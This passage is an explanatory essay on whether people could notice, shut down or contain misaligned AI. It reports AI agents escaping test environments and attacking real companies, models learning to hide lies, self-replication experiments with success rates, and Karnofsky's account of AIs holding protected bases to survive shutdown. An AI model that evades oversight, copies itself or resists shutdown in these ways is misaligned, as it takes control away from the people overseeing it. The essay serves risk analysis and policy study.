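He gives three reasons why warnings may not be enough. First, a quick fix may hide a problem instead of solving it. If developers penalise a model for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Second, more capable systems will give fewer warnings, even if they are no better aligned. An AI may learn how useful power is at about the same time as it learns to avoid getting caught, so the period of open misbehaviour could be very short. Third, some developers may continue despite the warnings because they think the risk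 is small or the rewards are worth it.

Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue began to reach the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He accepts that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which might lead people to act sooner.

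The response to the July 2026 incident was faster. A week after OpenAI disclosed it, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three in which its models had left the test environment and intruded on real companies. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of its 122 test runs. By late August, OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold.

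These reviews show one advantage of having several developers. A failure at one gave the others a reason to check their own systems for the same problem. If a single project were far ahead, it might be the only one whose models could fail in that way, and it could keep the failure secret.

But the response was mostly voluntary. 80,000 Hours points out that more than 100 companies signed a non-binding pledge on defence against AI cyberattacks. Better-secured tests may also be the kind of quick fix Carlsmith warns about. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She says agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for any remaining holes if they are still motivated to cheat. She wants developers to learn how to train models without that motive, under rules that apply to every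 company.

### Corrective feedback

Carlsmith expects governments and companies to respond to a serious incident with recalls, laws, international agreements and new safety standards, perhaps including bans that would have seemed impossible beforehand. These responses could make later failures less likely or easier to correct.

Carlsmith's main example is nuclear power. After several well-known accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on it considerably, even though it was useful. He thinks these cutbacks may have done more harm than good. He also says that in 1950 he would have expected far more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021, and that people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

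Like a reactor accident, an AI agent's attack on a company has a date, a victim and an owner whom people can blame. But a country can close its reactors without worrying that someone has copied them, while AI can be copied, and many developers in many countries can train it. As with climate change, each may expect to lose business by holding back. This suggests that a dramatic incident could quickly change the practices of the company responsible, but that changing everyone's would take far longer. The nuclear example also shows that a strong reaction can be poorly directed.

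Fast takeoff makes feedback less useful because a new law or safety standard may arrive after several more generations of AI. Even with years to respond, people may watch accidents get worse without fixing the cause if safe systems remain more expensive or less capable than unsafe ones.

Frequent AI failures could force governments to work together. The Rogue Replication Timeline, an alternative version of *AI 2027* by a different writer, describes self-copying AIs spreading from the middle of 2026. In this scenario, constant crises sustain the political will to cooperate, and the United States ends up sharing power instead of dominating the world. The story is fiction, and repeated crises could just as well make governments blame each other. But a single system that stayed undetected while waiting for its chance would give governments no such reason to cooperate.

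### More developers and greater dependence

More developers also means more chances for something to go wrong. If each has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 14 percent with three developers and 64 percent with twenty. People would survive many of these failures and could learn from them, but they might not survive all of them.

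Carlsmith adds that developers who spend less on safety may be able to improve their systems faster, so the least careful companies could end up with the most powerful AI. He doesn't consider this inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, but regulation, lawsuits and customer demand have kept them from abandoning safety.

People may also find it hard to give up an AI they know is dangerous. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power if they had the chance. A pandemic would create enormous pressure to use them. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to those that accepted it, and the chimpanzees would gain more and more influence outside the laboratory.

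When there are many AI systems, the greatest weakness of shutdown is people's dependence on them. People might be able to stop any one system, but if AI ran hospitals, payments and power grids, stopping many systems at once could do as much damage as the attack people were trying to prevent. They might therefore delay until the systems were harder to stop.

### Karnofsky on AIs that protect themselves

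In 2022 Karnofsky considered how a large population of misaligned AIs might survive an attempt to switch them off. Most of their servers would be at a few sites, so people could shut down most of the AIs by attacking or disconnecting those sites. The AIs would therefore want at least one base that people could not or would not shut down.

He suggests that such a base might be secure for legal, practical or military reasons. It might officially belong to people working with the AIs, so the authorities would have no obvious grounds to raid it. A company might believe its servers were doing ordinary work. Or the base might be strong enough, or well enough protected by a government, that an attack did not seem worth the losses, as with many small countries today. In each case, people might know something was wrong without agreeing on how serious it was.

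A base also has drawbacks for the AIs. Large numbers of servers use a lot of electricity and factories need deliveries, so investigators could look for signs that scattered copies would not leave. The base would also be much harder to keep secret if even a few of the AIs people used to search for it were honest.

Karnofsky doesn't think people could avoid the problem just by running very few AIs. The world would then be full of computers that could run AI but weren't doing so, which he describes in the researcher Carl Shulman's words as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI would have little competition for those machines. Running few AIs would avoid the dependence that comes with running many, but unless governments also tracked the chips, it would leave unused computing power for an AI that escaped.

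He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time. In civil wars and revolutions, people often go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. A reader objected that revolutions divide people, whereas nearly everyone would have reason to oppose an AI takeover. That is a real difference, although the reader added that humanity hasn't always united against common threats.

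### How well AI systems can copy themselves

Shutting down any one machine will not stop an AI that can spread to others. In 2024, METR described this threat as "rogue replication", in which AI agents gain resources and avoid shutdown. Researchers have since measured parts of it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that models could not yet reliably complete some key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Three months later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested a route that does not involve renting in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy an AI model onto it and start the copy.

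| Model | Released | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. GPT-5.4 declined the task in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate to about 15 percent.

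The Qwen models did copy themselves. One small enough to run on a single high-end chip succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Given one instruction, it spread through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy breaking into the next machine without human help. The researchers stopped the experiment after the third new copy.

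The targets were easy. Each machine had one simple flaw and no active defences, and the researchers told the models where to find the flaw. A real escaped AI would have to discover vulnerable machines with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. Because the researchers instructed the models to spread, the tests measured their ability to do so and not their inclination. Air and colleagues also report that success on the UK AI Security Institute's own replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

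As in an epidemic, the number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy would have to try more than three suitable machines. At 6 percent, the rate for a larger Qwen model on the third machine in a chain, it would have to try at least 17. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without preventing every break-in, if they make suitable machines scarce and remove copies quickly.

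Shutdown and containment are difficult because copying can be much faster than detection. Making a copy took between 30 and 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Defenders can see the transfer of about 119 gigabytes needed to copy the larger Qwen model, but companies that work with AI routinely move files like that.

### Global measures against an AI that has spread

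Governments might have to consider extreme measures if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened human survival. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. It does not cover attempts to deter or persuade the AI, or local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

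The first is to set off nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. A single explosion gives a really strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about

(150 million × 10%) / 100,000 = 150

Even then, the AI might survive. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without trying it. They would probably badly damage power grids, which people would need in order to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

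The second measure is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers several ways to attempt this, and each has a serious weakness:

- The US government could try to take control of the companies that carry most of the world's traffic, but most of these are probably based abroad.
- It could shut down the 13 root servers behind the system of internet names. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, but the names exist mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI might manage without them.
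- It could disconnect the physical network. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and many private links.

All of these measures would seriously disrupt finance, public safety and industry. They would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it without the internet.

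The third measure is to use other AI. One kind of program would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but they are highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control, while a strictly limited one might fail. The defending program would have an important advantage, because people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could take over.

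That advantage depends on people still controlling most data centres. It would be large if a few copies of an AI had escaped while competing systems were about equally capable, and much smaller if the rogue AI was already running most of the economy. Vermeer concludes that none of the measures is reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on preventing such a crisis.

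### Plans and duties before an emergency

Some of the necessary planning is ordinary. RAND found in 2025 that governments and developers had no shared understanding of which abilities could lead to loss of control, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends agreed procedures for raising the alarm, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers, and containment measures that developers can use quickly. It also suggests that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. A company that had rehearsed the decision to stop a test might have taken the warnings of June 2026 more seriously.

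MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide on demand, which goes much further than stopping one system. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, calls the technical, legal and institutional arrangements this would require an "Off Switch". They favour a halt, but argue that even people who don't should want the ability to impose one. The Off Switch would depend largely on monitoring and controlling specialised chips. They list what an emergency plan should contain as one of the open research questions.

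This kind of off switch would be most useful when many developers are competing and stopping one leaves the others running. It would be less effective against models that people have already downloaded, especially those small enough to run on a single chip.

Existing laws deal with narrower cases. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. A California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down the copies under their own control. A company could have met either requirement and still had no way to stop a copy that had escaped. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced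 AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their rules on AI self-copying. Anthropic's safety policy once treated the ability to replicate as a reason to require stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, a 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. Both companies made these changes while the measured ability was rising quickly, though they could argue that other rules, such as those on hacking, cover the danger.

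### If neither side can remove the other

People might be unable to remove a misaligned AI, or unwilling to accept the damage that removing it would cause. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with so many backups that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every computer. Another AI might control weapons that would make continued fighting disastrous. In such cases, people might compromise with the AI or confine it to a limited domain, and end up sharing power with it instead of losing power entirely.

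Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts the arrangement would last. An AI with long-term goals that had taken power once would still have reason to want more, and it would have opportunities to take it as long as it remained present.

Political scientists have a general theory of when such compromises hold, which treats war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose that people and an AI are dividing something worth 100, such as the world's computing power. In a war, the AI would have a 40 percent chance of winning all of it, and fighting would cost the AI 10 and people 20. War is therefore worth

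40 − 10 = 30 to the AI

60 − 20 = 40 to people

Any deal that gives the AI between 30 and 60 is better for both sides than fighting. Because fighting destroys value, such a deal always exists if both sides agree on the odds and expect each other to keep the bargain.

An AI and the people trying to stop it may disagree about its odds of winning a fight. If the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance, it won't accept a deal that gives it less than 70 percent of what is at stake. If people think its chance is 30 percent, they won't offer more than 50 percent. Each side would rather fight than accept the other's best offer, though at least one of them is badly mistaken about the odds.

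A deal can also fail because the balance of power is changing. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI's chance of winning a fight is 40 percent today but will be 90 percent next year. It could then insist on at least 80, leaving people with at most 20. Fighting now is worth 40 to people, so they may prefer to attack at once, even if the AI offers generous terms and sincerely means to keep them.

Simon Goldstein, co-author of *The Polarity Problem*, has applied this theory to war between AIs and humans. He argues that both causes of failure are especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and can grow suddenly. His remedies include measuring these abilities better and limiting how fast they grow.

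Under this theory, people have little hope of a good deal if one AI has a decisive strategic advantage. If the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war and would lose only 1 percent of what is at stake by fighting, it has no reason to accept less than 98 percent. People have more bargaining power when many AIs compete, because they might find allies among the AIs and each AI has to consider who else would gain from a war. But a deal could strengthen one AI against the others, so the others might try to prevent the deal. People would also need to control an AI's supply of chips to enforce a limit on its growth, and they could do that only if containment had partly succeeded.
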